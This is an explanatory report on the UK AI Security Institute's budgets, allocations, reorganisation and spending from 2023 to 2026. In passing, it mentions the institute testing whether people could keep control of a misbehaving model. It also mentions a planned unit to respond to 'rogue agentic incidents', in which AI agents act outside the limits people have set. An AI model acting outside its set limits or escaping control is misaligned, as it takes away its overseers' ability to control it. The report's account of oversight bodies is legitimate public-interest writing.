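# Funding, computing power and staff of the UK AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

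## What is the AI Security Institute, and who decides its budget?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests advanced AI systems. Its researchers examine leading models before and after companies release them. They ask, for instance, how far a model could help someone carry out a cyber attack, how well its safety features resist misuse, and whether people could keep control of a model that did not behave as its developers intended. According to its website, the institute also informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries about the risks and supports research into remedies, partly through more than £15 million in grants. It is not a regulator, and it relies on companies for early access to their models, though their cooperation varies. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said in September 2026 that the institute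 had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model.

The AI Security Institute has had four names. The government announced it in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million of start-up funding, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release that day, ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech and announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, though Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. Anyone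 searching for information about its funding needs all four names, as some sources still use old ones. LBC was still writing "AI Safety Institute" in September 2026.

### A directorate inside a ministry

The government set up the institute as a directorate, or division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a ministry created in 2023. The institute is not a separate legal entity, so its staff are DSIT civil servants and its contracts are DSIT contracts.

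The institute can look more independent than it is. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chairs it, and it has an advisory board and its own website and logo. It describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government", but that refers to how it tries to work rather than where its money comes from.

The institute's legal form affects what evidence is available about its finances. Many public bodies that operate at some distance from a ministry publish their own audited accounts every year. Building Digital UK, the government's broadband agency, did so while it was also part of DSIT, because it was an executive agency. The institute publishes no accounts, so the evidence for what it received and spent comes from the ministry's plans and accounts, ministers' answers in Parliament, and the institute's own disclosures. Its website gives "£66m in funding per financial year" (1 April to 31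 March), but no audited figure for spending.

### How money reaches the institute

The institute's budget starts with the Treasury's spending review, which sets each ministry's spending limits for several years ahead. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, published the current review in June 2025. It fixed budgets for day-to-day spending up to 2028-29 and for investment up to 2029-30.

Those are two separate limits. Resource spending covers running costs, such as pay and rent. Capital spending covers investment, and UK budgets count most research and development as investment. An imaginary government research unit with £10 million a year might spend £3 million on pay for policy and office staff and rent for their building, £1 million on computers and £6 million on research projects. Its resource spending would be £3 million and its capital spending £7 million, although only £1 million of that bought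 equipment. A cut to capital spending can therefore reduce research as well as spending on buildings and machines.

Reviews also state changes either in cash terms, meaning the pounds in the document, or in real terms, meaning those pounds adjusted for inflation. If the institute received £66 million in two successive years and prices rose by 3% between them, its budget would be flat in cash terms. In the first year's prices, the second £66 million would be worth about £64.1 million, a real-terms cut of nearly 3%. In 2025, City AM's *Spending Review* reported that the Home Office, the Foreign Office and the Department for Transport faced real-terms cuts between 2026 and 2029, while Reeves put £2 billion into the government's AI action plan. She also expected ministries generally to find efficiencies of at least 1% a year.

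Once a ministry has its limits, its ministers and senior officials divide the money among their programmes. The institute's own budget is settled at this step, which is also the least public. If the Treasury has earmarked a sum for a particular purpose, the ministry has little left to decide. Otherwise the institute competes with everything else the ministry pays for. The resulting figure is called an allocation, meaning money the ministry has assigned to the institute in advance.

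Each ministry then puts its yearly spending plans to the House of Commons in a Main Estimate, and usually revises them early in the next calendar year in a Supplementary Estimate. MPs vote on the ministry's totals, not on the institute's budget, and the totals are far too large to work out the institute's share from them. Biometric Update's *UK boosts digital transformation spending with increased DSIT funding* reports that in DSIT's Main Estimate for 2026-27, the resource budget rose by £242.3 million and the capital budget by £722.9 million compared with the previous year's Supplementary Estimate. The combined increase of about £965 million is more than fourteen times the £66 million on the institute's website. The individual programmes the article lists are also much bigger than the institute. Building Digital UK alone had £33.2 million of resource and £648.3 million of capital money.

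A Budget, the Chancellor's yearly statement on tax and spending, can add to these plans after the spending review has closed. On 24 October 2026 the government set out about £600 million of AI-related funding, including an extra £120 million for the institute (CNA, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*). The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the sum would be in the Budget due four days later, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that John Healey, Reeves's successor as Chancellor, announced it there.

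None of the three reports attaches a number of years to the £120 million, and without one nobody can turn it into an annual budget. Another item in the same package shows how much this can matter. CNA lists an extra £23 million for research on the economic impact of AI. HM Treasury

 officials, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), describe what looks like the same work as costing £10 million per year. If the two are the same, the larger number covers a little over two years. The £120 million may likewise be a total for several years.

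Before a ministry can spend money announced this way, the money must also be added to the ministry's spending limits, and Parliament must approve it in an estimate. Budgets can cut funding too. LBC's *Healey warns of more ‘hard decisions’ and departmental spending cuts* reported that in the October 2026 Budget the government asked ministries to reduce their capital budgets by 1% each between 2027-28 and 2029-30 to help pay for defence, with a new spending review to follow in 2027.

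The last step comes after the financial year ends, when the ministry publishes its annual report and accounts. These give the outturn, which is what the ministry actually spent. Outturn can be lower than the allocation if, for example, posts stay empty or a contract starts late. It is the most reliable kind of figure because the National Audit Office checks the accounts. However, the audit covers the ministry as a whole, and the ministry does not have to show a directorate's spending separately.

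### The 2026 reorganisation

Until July 2026, the ministry responsible for the institute was DSIT. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Andy Burnham scrapped DSIT on his first day as Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office explained the new arrangement on 22 July in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Science and innovation went to an enlarged business ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture ministry. Responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute "will move to the Cabinet Office", the ministry that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates government.

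The fact sheet also announced a new "AI Taskforce" at the centre of government to drive the government's overall strategy on AI. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) named Ollie Ilott as its head in August. The unit is different from the Taskforce of 2023, and the institute remains a separate organisation.

Since then the Cabinet Office has acted as the institute's parent department. Its spokesperson responded on the institute's behalf in September, when the Financial Times story about Anthropic broke, and called the institute the best-funded body of its kind in the world. Two weeks later the Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the end of November, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked the institute to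 publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks, and said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

Other evidence about which department the institute belongs to is weaker than it looks, on both sides. On 12 October the government issued a press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), in the joint names of the Cabinet Office, the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture ministry. But the National Cyber Security Centre is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, so being listed there doesn't show which department a body belongs to. On the other side, the AI Security Institute still described itself on its website in mid-October as a research organisation within DSIT, but this is probably a leftover, because it used much the same words in June, before the reorganisation.

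Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, attends cabinet and holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and DBIST, as Raconteur noted, so his position does not settle the matter either. Both ministries put their names to his speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), in which he gave the institute a significant role in shaping technical standards.

The announcements cover who directs the institute and who speaks for it, but leave open who holds its budget. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet gives no date for the transfer, no sum of money and no number of staff. DSIT had drawn up its Main Estimate for 2026-27 before the reorganisation, so the institute began that financial year on DSIT's budget. When a function changes ministries, the money normally follows in the Supplementary Estimate, which lowers the old ministry's limit and raises the new one's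 by the same amount. Such an entry, or a clear answer from a minister, would show whether the Cabinet Office now pays for the institute, and from what date. It is unclear whether any money had been transferred by late 2026, or whether any staff had formally moved to the Cabinet Office's payroll.

The move may itself cause problems. Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, and Raconteur cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that each new ministry costs at least £15 million to set up. The move could also make the institute's funding harder to follow. If its budget moves from one ministry's accounts to another's, readers could mistake the transfer for new money in the Cabinet Office's figures or for a cut in the old ministry's. The £120 million from the October Budget adds to the difficulty because reports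 name the institute as the recipient but don't say which ministry holds the money.

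## What was the first £100 million for, and how was it used?

The institute's funding began on 24 April 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and technology secretary Michelle Donelan announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, images or other data so that one system can do many different tasks. In the UK government's press release that day, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers described the sum as "initial start-up funding". This wording left room for more money later, but ministers did not promise any or say how many years the £100 million had to last.

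The announcement also mentioned around £900 million for computing, which was separate from the Taskforce's £100 million. The Chancellor had already announced the computing money at the Budget, for a very large "exascale" supercomputer and for the AI Research Resource, a group of AI supercomputers for researchers. Ministers wanted the Taskforce to help steer that investment.

Most of the April announcement was about economic growth and public services. Ministers wanted Britain to have its own "sovereign" capability in foundation models, and hospitals, schools and businesses to use them. The Taskforce would invest the £100 million in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", which roughly meant the means to build and run models, and buying AI for public services. Ministers expected the first public service pilots within six months. Donelan also said that the Taskforce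 would give priority to making the models safe and reliable, mainly because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they didn't trust.

A month later an MP asked what the government was doing to support research into large language models and their development. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, DSIT minister Scully (2023) cited the £100 million and the Taskforce's job of developing the UK's capability faster. At that point ministers still treated the money as support for building AI as well as for making it safe.

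### How safety became the main purpose

The emphasis had changed by 18 June, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a key focus for the coming months would be safety research ahead of an international AI safety summit that autumn. The announcement still mentioned building UK capability, but not procurement or pilots in public services.

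On 7 September the Taskforce changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate the risks of those models, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. The report lists no public service pilots, though the six-month target was less than seven weeks away. It is unclear whether any pilot began on time or whether the Taskforce funded one.

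Hogarth denied that he had dropped the other aims. Baroness Harding, a member of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, asked him on 12 September whether the Taskforce was now about reducing risks rather than creating opportunities for the UK. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that he answered "not at all" and called it a matter of sequence. He said security risks came first because the harm from being late could be large, and that the Taskforce would build up its other work in parallel. A week later, the government still listed safety research, UK capability and uses of AI in the public sector as the Taskforce's aims, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes parliamentary records.

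The Taskforce formally became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November. The institute kept the safety research and model testing. Markson (2023) reported the next day, in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, that DSIT itself kept the work on public sector uses and UK capability. The institute was also part of DSIT, so in practice policy teams elsewhere in the ministry took over that work.

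Ministers later disagreed about how much had changed. In a hearing published by UK Parliament, Viscount Camrose, a DSIT minister, accepted that the government's emphasis had shifted towards safety after its AI white paper of March 2023. In another, Donelan rejected a similar suggestion, arguing that the government was dealing with the risks so that it could seize the opportunities. She was right that the government had not given up on the opportunities, since DSIT kept that work. But Camrose's account fits the documents on the Taskforce better, because ministers had said in April that the money would go on infrastructure and procurement, and by November neither was part of the institute's job.

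Ministers had never said how much of the £100 million was for each purpose. When the two other aims went to policy teams at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), some of the money may have gone with them, or all of it may have stayed with the institute. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published on 2 November 2023, nevertheless counted the whole £100 million as spending on AI safety and used it to claim that the UK was providing more funding for AI safety than any other country. Some press coverage had already left out the original aims. In September, Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* said that the government had created the Taskforce to carry out safety research and advise on AI's risks and opportunities. Anyone who relies on these later accounts will probably overestimate how much money the government had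 set aside for safety in April.

### What "delegated authority" meant for spending

In June the government had also promised that the Taskforce would work with the "same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, which it had set up in 2020 under the venture capitalist Kate Bingham to secure Covid-19 vaccines. Like Bingham, Hogarth was an investor from outside the civil service who took no pay and had a direct line to the Prime Minister.

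In government finance, delegated authority normally means permission to commit money up to a set limit without asking anyone more senior. The Treasury sets these limits for each ministry, which passes smaller ones down to its officials. For example, a unit with a £5 million limit could sign a £2 million contract itself but would need approval from above for a £20 million one. The June announcement gives no such limit for the AI taskforce. It says only that the chair and his team would be able to "make decisions at pace".

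In its September progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce described a much more ordinary arrangement. The Treasury controlled the Taskforce's spending in the same way as the rest of DSIT's, and the spending would go into DSIT's annual accounts. DSIT's permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, was the accounting officer, the official who answers personally to Parliament for how a ministry uses its money. A senior civil servant who reported to her oversaw the Taskforce's officials.

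So Hogarth could set the direction, but he did not have a separate fund to spend as he liked. "Delegated authority" most likely meant quicker decisions within DSIT's normal limits. DSIT could have given the unit a special spending limit without announcing it, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### What the Taskforce had spent by March 2024

At the September hearing, eleven weeks after he took the job, the Lords committee asked Hogarth how he intended to spend the money. He said that it would go mainly on bringing expert AI researchers into government. Baroness Harding pointed out that £100 million would pay for quite a lot of them, and he said that he had ten so far. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, then asked whether the whole sum was for salaries. Hogarth replied that he was only describing what he had spent it on up to then.

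Pay for a team of ten could use up only a small part of £100 million. At a hypothetical £250,000 each per year, including pensions and other overheads, they would have cost £2.5 million a year. Even with a much bigger team and the civil servants who supported it, most of the money would still have been unspent that autumn, unless the Taskforce had signed some large contracts.

The Taskforce's first outside partners included ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests whether AI models could act autonomously in dangerous ways, and Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company. By the end of October it had 11 partners, according to Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). The first progress report gives no contract values, so some of these partnerships may have been expensive and others may have cost almost nothing. One partnership it describes, with the Collective Intelligence Project,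 was a secondment in which the non-profit's two founders joined the Taskforce for a time.

Some of the £100 million may also have gone on the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, since the Taskforce prepared research to present there. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request puts the department's spending on the summit at £27.7 million in the financial year 2023-24. But the department did not say which budget the money came from, and ministers had not mentioned a summit when they announced the £100 million in April 2023. There is no good reason to subtract the £27.7 million from the £100 million, or to count it as spending on the institute.

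According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the MP Graham Stringer asked in December 2023 what share of DSIT's resources went on AI. Munby said this was hard to define and gave staff numbers instead. About 120 of the ministry's little over 2,000 staff worked in dedicated AI teams. Her figure covered all of those teams, not just the institute, and neither she nor Donelan said how much the institute had spent.

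The summary of expenditure in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24*, published in September 2024, does not list the Taskforce's spending separately. The summary lists separate public bodies by name but groups the department's own spending, including the Taskforce's, under broad headings. Ofcom, the communications regulator, therefore has its own line for £5.6 million, although the Taskforce's start-up fund was many times larger. One of the broad headings, "Science and Research", came to £1,960.4 million.

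No outturn for the Taskforce or the institute in 2023-24 has been found, nor has a breakdown of the £100 million by financial year. DSIT may have published them, possibly in the detailed notes to the accounts or in the memoranda that ministries send to MPs with their estimates. The accounts also mention £100 million for a fund for AI in healthcare and up to £100 million for future telecommunications, either of which could be confused with this £100 million.

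### The November 2023 pledge

Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that the government would set up the AI Safety Institute, and he launched it a week later at the end of the summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* says he committed to investing in AI safety for the rest of the decade, but it gives no sum. On the same day, Donelan (2023) explained the institute's purpose in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to Baroness Stowell. The letter does not mention the institute's funding, but she enclosed the government's paper on the institute, which does mention it.

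In that paper the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised the institute "a continuation of the Taskforce’s 2024 to 2025 funding as an annual amount" until the end of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds".

The government promised to repeat the amount the Taskforce was due to receive in 2024-25, which the paper does not give. This was not a pledge of £100 million a year. The wording shows that DSIT had planned the Taskforce's funding beyond March 2024, but not whether the money for 2024-25 was the remainder of the £100 million, new money, or some of each.

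The value of the government's pledge cannot be calculated without the allocation for 2024-25, and halving the £100 million is not a safe way to estimate it. Even if the money covered exactly two years, the split may have been uneven. If £30 million was for 2023-24 and £70 million for 2024-25, the pledge was worth £70 million a year, or £350 million over the five financial years from 2025-26 to 2029-30. If the split was £60 million and £40 million, the pledge was worth £40 million a year, or £200 million in all. A larger second year seems more likely, because Hogarth found only one frontier AI researcher in the ministry when he arrived in June 2023 and was still hiring that autumn, but this is a guess about timing and cannot produce a figure.

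The paper also does not mention inflation. Read literally, "an annual amount" means a budget that stays flat in cash terms, which would lose about 9% of its value by 2029-30 if inflation were 2% a year. The government said it would pay for the institute out of its investment in research and development, which was due to reach £20 billion in 2024-25. The money therefore came from a total that ministers had already announced, and most of it would probably count as capital spending.

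The condition gave the government a good deal of freedom, because the paper does not specify what the institute would have to demonstrate, who would judge it, or when. In practice the Treasury and the ministry would decide through the usual budget process. The institute could cite the pledge in that process, but the pledge did not set any money aside.

The pledge was weaker still because any funding it promised beyond 2024-25 depended on a future spending review and the outcome of a general election. The most recent spending review, in 2021, had set ministries' budgets only up to 2024-25, and the election was due by January 2025 at the latest.

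## How much money has the institute been given each year?

In November 2023 the government promised to continue the Taskforce's funding until the end of the decade, but did not state the amount. The first official figure for a single year seems to have come in April 2025, two years after the Taskforce began. DSIT allocated the institute £66 million for 2025-26, later raised this to £69 million, and planned £60 million a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30. In October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million, but did not say what period it covered.

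The yearly figures come from four DSIT documents. *DSIT research and development (R&D) allocations for 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2025) came out on 4 April 2025. *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (DSIT, 2025), which covers the following four years, came out on 30 October. The other two are memoranda explaining the ministry's estimates to MPs. DSIT wrote one for the Supplementary Estimate of 2025-26 and published another, for the Main Estimate of 2026-27, on 27 May 2026 (DSIT, 2026). The table gives the figures from all four in cash terms, along with the £100 million of 2023 and the £120 million that HM Treasury announced.

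| Financial year | Announced | Allocated | Outturn | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023-24 | £100m for the Taskforce, no period given | No figure found | No figure found | UK government, April 2023 |
| 2024-25 | No separate sum | No figure found | Nil recorded as research (see below) | DSIT, Supplementary Estimate memorandum |
| 2025-26 | No separate sum | £66m, later £69m | No figure found | DSIT, April 2025 allocations; DSIT, Supplementary Estimate memorandum |
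| 2026-27 | Part of £240m | £60m | Year not over | DSIT, October 2025 plans; DSIT, Main Estimate memorandum |
| 2027-28 | Part of £240m | £60m | | DSIT, October 2025 plans |
| 2028-29 | Part of £240m | £60m | | DSIT, October 2025 plans |
| 2029-30 | Part of £240m | £60m | | DSIT, October 2025 plans |
| Years not stated | £120m extra | No figure found | | HM Treasury, October 2026 |

The later allocations are less certain than the earlier ones. In October 2025 DSIT said it would manage its research money more flexibly. It might move funds between years, reuse unspent programme money, or cut back investments that were not delivering results. It therefore described its figures as a guide that would not necessarily match actual spending. In the two memoranda, it added that its breakdown of research spending was not a firm commitment. The government has since abolished DSIT, and if the Cabinet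 Office takes over the budget, it may make its own plans.

### Where the £66 million comes from

The institute's website gives its funding as £66 million "per financial year", which suggests a standing budget. The earliest official source for the figure appears to be DSIT's April 2025 allocations, which cover only 2025-26. DSIT allocated a research budget of £13.9 billion, and the institute's share was a little under 0.5%.

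By the time of the Supplementary Estimate, DSIT had raised the institute's research budget for the year by £3.0 million, to £69.0 million. It did not explain the increase. The money may have come from unused research funds that DSIT moved between programmes that year, but this is a guess.

The £69 million is the better figure for what the institute had available in 2025-26, though it is a budget, and the institute may have spent less. DSIT (2026) published its *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* on 14 July. The overview describes the institute's work but does not include its spending. The detailed accounts that follow are the first place to look for the actual amount spent.

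The £66 million was the institute's opening budget for one year. It was out of date by April 2026 at the latest, when the £60 million allocation took effect, but press reports have still repeated it as the normal annual amount. An article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge AI, "thanks to" £240 million it got in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The £240 million is the total for the four years after the one in which the institute had £66 million. It works out at £60 million a year and does not come on top of a £66 million annual budget.

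### The missing figures for 2023-24 and 2024-25

The Supplementary Estimate memorandum appears to show that the institute spent nothing on research in 2024-25. DSIT compares each body's research budget for 2025-26 with what that body spent the year before, and the institute's increase is the full £69.0 million. DSIT explains that the institute had recorded no research spending for 2024-25 because "AISI was established at the start of 2025-26".

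This is wrong. The government launched the institute in November 2023, and even the change of name from "Safety" to "Security" came in February 2025, before the new financial year began. DSIT itself had called the £66 million "continued investment" in April 2025. Most likely, the institute got its own line in the research budget that month, and DSIT had previously recorded its spending under another heading. If so, the zero results from how DSIT kept its books and doesn't measure the institute's spending. The earlier heading may have been "other DSIT programmes", which came to about £624 million in 2024-25 by the memorandum's figures.

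No parliamentary answer found for this report gives a yearly budget for 2023-24 or 2024-25 either. The budgets can't be worked out reliably from the other figures, because DSIT referred to "continued investment" without saying that the level of funding was unchanged, and the first £100 million may not have lasted two years or all gone to the institute. If the institute also received £66 million in 2024-25, and the £100 million covered exactly two years, £34 million would be left for 2023-24, which is a believable amount for a team that was still hiring.

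This gap also makes it impossible to check whether the government kept its 2023 promise to repeat the 2024-25 amount every year. A budget of £60 million would break the promise if the institute received £66 million in 2024-25, but would more than keep it if it received £50 million.

### The £240 million settlement

The £240 million first appeared in the spending review of June 2025. Civil Service World reported at the time that the institute would get it out of the £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The report didn't give a period for this funding, although it described another part of the ministry's settlement as covering "the next three years". Applying those three years to the institute would give £80 million a year, an apparent rise of about a fifth on £66 million.

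The funding actually covers four years. In October, DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* listed £240 million for the institute over the spending review period ending in 2029-30. Plans that DSIT published the same day show £60 million a year from 2026-27. This is almost certainly the money announced in June, since the amount is identical and the press release says the allocations came out of the spending review's total for research. Adding the two announcements would count it twice.

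The allocations reduced the institute's budget, although the press release presented them as a boost and DSIT's research budget as a whole was growing. The four-year settlement was £24 million less than the £264 million needed to maintain the original 2025-26 allocation of £66 million a year, and £36 million less than needed to maintain the revised allocation of £69 million.

DSIT confirmed the lower figure in May 2026. Its memorandum for 2026-27 shows £60 million for the institute, £9.0 million or 13% less than the final 2025-26 budget. In it, DSIT says only that the fall was "in line with the Spending Review settlement" and does not explain why the settlement was lower.

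This is hard to reconcile with a footnote to the October plans, where DSIT says the institute's funding reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations". If those operations cost £66 million or £69 million in 2025-26, the institute would have to run them for less from 2026-27 or find money elsewhere. The 2025-26 budget may also have included one-off costs. DSIT doesn't say which of these it expected.

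DSIT had some room to give the institute more. *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), by the advocacy group Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), notes that DSIT had not yet allocated £3.1 billion of its £58.5 billion research budget for the four years. In May 2026 DSIT had still not formally divided up the £797 million listed under "other DSIT programmes" for 2026-27. But the institute's figure was still £60 million, as in the settlement.

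### Do running costs come on top?

All these yearly figures come from tables of research and development spending. If DSIT paid some of the institute's running costs from its day-to-day budget, the institute's full cost would be higher than £60 million.

The research budget probably includes much of the institute's staff pay. DSIT's tables use the Frascati definition of research, an international standard that counts researchers' salaries, and many of the costs of supporting them, as research spending. Staff who advise ministers or handle communications fit that definition less well. The institute is also part of a ministry, so it may use lawyers, recruiters and offices that the ministry pays for centrally.

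DSIT's Main Estimate memorandum divides the ministry's £917.8 million of day-to-day spending for 2026-27 among five headings, none of which is the institute. Two could include some of the institute's costs: £368.8 million for the ministry's core administration, and £147.1 million for digital, broadcasting and media, which also covers AI policy. Neither figure shows the institute's share, so it is unclear whether the institute receives anything on top of the £60 million.

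Spending can also move between budget headings while the work stays the same. When the UK Space Agency became part of DSIT in April 2026, the cost of its corporate staff moved from the capital budget to the administration budget. DSIT also moved £21.5 million of cloud computing costs from capital to day-to-day spending. DSIT gave the settlement as its reason for the fall from £69 million to £60 million. If the £21.5 million included any of the institute's cloud bills, some of that fall would be a change of heading rather than a loss of money, but there is no evidence that it did.

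In the April 2025 allocations, DSIT put the money for the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers, in the budget of UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding agency. The institute's £66 million for 2025-26 therefore did not include funding for these machines, regardless of any use the institute made of them.

### The extra £120 million

HM Treasury described the £120 million announced in October 2026 as an "additional" investment, which most naturally means on top of the £240 million already planned. It said that the institute would use the money to test new AI systems, carry out research and develop technical standards. *Budget Bytes* (2026), an analysis by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, treats the Budget's AI security funding as new but describes the quantum funding as repackaged existing money. techUK was not a neutral observer,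 because it had asked for more funding for the institute before the Budget and welcomed the result as a win. Still, the distinction it drew suggests that it had checked which money was new.

The Treasury release gives no period for the £120 million. It gives one for the AI Economics Institute's extra £23 million, which covers "the next three years", although at the £10 million a year mentioned in the same release, that money would last just over two.

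The Treasury's Budget costings are the obvious place to look for a yearly breakdown of the £120 million, since they normally show the effect of each measure year by year. No such breakdown has been found. Until one is, the yearly amounts can only be estimated for different possible periods.

If the money is spread evenly over the three years from 2027-28 to 2029-30, it would add £40 million a year, giving the institute £60 million in 2026-27 and £100 million in each of the following years. If it is spread evenly over the four years from 2026-27, it would add £30 million a year, giving the institute £90 million each year. In both cases, the institute would receive £360 million over the four years to March 2030, an average of £90 million a year.

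The three-year case looks more likely. The Budget of 28 October 2026 came almost seven months into the financial year, and Parliament would normally approve any extra money for that year only in early 2027, leaving the institute a few weeks to spend £30 million with full approval. Three years would also match the period for the AI Economics Institute. But the Treasury could have spread the money unevenly, with less at first while the institute recruits, or chosen a period that runs beyond 2030.

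The yearly amount may also depend on whether the money is capital or resource, because the 2025 spending review set resource budgets for one year fewer than capital budgets. If much of the £120 million is for running costs, it may have to be spent over a shorter period, with more in each year. Either way, the spending review planned for 2027 could change the amounts for later years.

### What else was in the Budget's AI package

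The £120 million was part of a much larger set of announcements that also funded other bodies, so reports of the total can overstate the institute's funding. CNA, for example, described the whole package of about £600 million as AI security funding in its headline, although it included money for chip design, local government and a prize for AI that solves common problems. After the Budget, techUK put the total at more than £700 million, of which at least £415 million was for security. The institute's £120 million is about 29% of that £415 million.

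The largest security item is £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. According to HM Treasury, £100 million of this will go to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The other £65 million is for monitoring diseases and developing medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The institute studies whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but it does not receive the lab's funding or credits.

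Two other items are for cyber defence. The National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend British networks, gets £60 million, including a £25 million fund for British companies. The National Cyber Security Centre had already announced the shield in May, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). Another £70 million is for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. That centre will be at the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Professional Security (2026). The same article reports £154 million for strengthening cyber defences, which probably includes both items, so adding all three figures would count some of the money twice.

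The government's Sovereign AI programme, which invests in British AI companies, received £140 million. techUK divides this into £60 million for its investment fund and £80 million for buying research and development from companies. The Treasury had given £60 million for the second part a few days earlier. Some of those contracts will be for AI security and assurance (checking that systems work safely), which is close to the institute's field, but the money belongs to Sovereign AI. techUK also gives "£120m+" as the total for a different part of the package, which supports AI in local economies and public services.

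The hardest item to attribute is £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit. Professional Security says that the unit will "investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents", meaning cases in which AI agents act outside the limits people have set for them. The institute could plausibly run the unit, because it already tests models for this kind of behaviour. So could the National Cyber Security Centre, because responding to an incident may involve defending computer networks under attack. Professional Security does not say who will run the unit, which is missing from both the Treasury's list of security measures and techUK's. If the institute is in charge, the Budget gave it £160 million. Without evidence of that, the £40 million should not be counted in its budget.

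## What does the institute spend its money on?

The institute spends its money mainly on staff, computing, outside contractors and research grants. Neither the institute nor DSIT appears to have published a breakdown. Contract notices and grant announcements show a good deal about contractors and grants, but there is no public figure for computing or for pay, and pay is probably the largest cost. UK ministries also list individual payments above £25,000, though nobody seems to have used these lists to total the institute's spending.

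### Pay

A rough estimate of the pay bill has to start from the number of staff. In August 2026 *The Alignment Project*, the website of the AI Security Institute's largest grant programme, put the institute's technical staff (researchers and engineers) at "over 100". The institute also employs policy and operations staff, who usually earn less. The table estimates the pay bill for a smaller and a larger team and subtracts each from the £69 million research budget for 2025-26.

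| | Smaller team | Larger team |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 100 at £90,000 | 150 at £120,000 |
| Other staff | 100 at £50,000 | 150 at £60,000 |
| Total salaries | £14.0m | £27.0m |
| Total with 40% added for pensions and National Insurance | £19.6m | £37.8m |
| Left from £69m | £49.4m | £31.2m |

On these assumptions, pay takes between 28% and 55% of the budget. The average salaries, the number of other staff and the 40% are guesses. DSIT may also have paid some staff from its day-to-day budget, in which case more of the £69 million was available for other spending.

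### Computing and access to models

Testing a model means running it many times, which costs money whether the institute rents the computers or uses the developer's. The institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to its director (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). It has not said how much these tests cost.

The institute advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants, but it is unclear whether it pays for that access. AI companies normally charge customers by how much they use a model. If the companies waive these charges for the institute, that contribution would not appear in its budget.

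### Contracts with outside organisations

DSIT signed the institute's contracts, and the four largest found add up to £17.2 million. Two of them are worth £5 million each.

One contract is with Prolific, which recruits people for online research. DSIT wanted participants for about 20 "human uplift" studies, which measure how much an AI model improves what people can do, and for 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people (DSIT, 2025). The uplift studies would have about 200 participants each and last about four hours. Most of the others would have about 1,000 participants each and last 10 to 90 minutes.

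The £5 million is probably an upper limit. Forty of the larger studies at 90 minutes each, plus the uplift studies, would take about 76,000 hours of participants' time. Spending the whole sum on them would work out at about £66 an hour, which is a lot for an online study. DSIT may have been allowing for specialists, who cost more, or for much bigger studies, since the notice permits up to 25,000 participants in one study.

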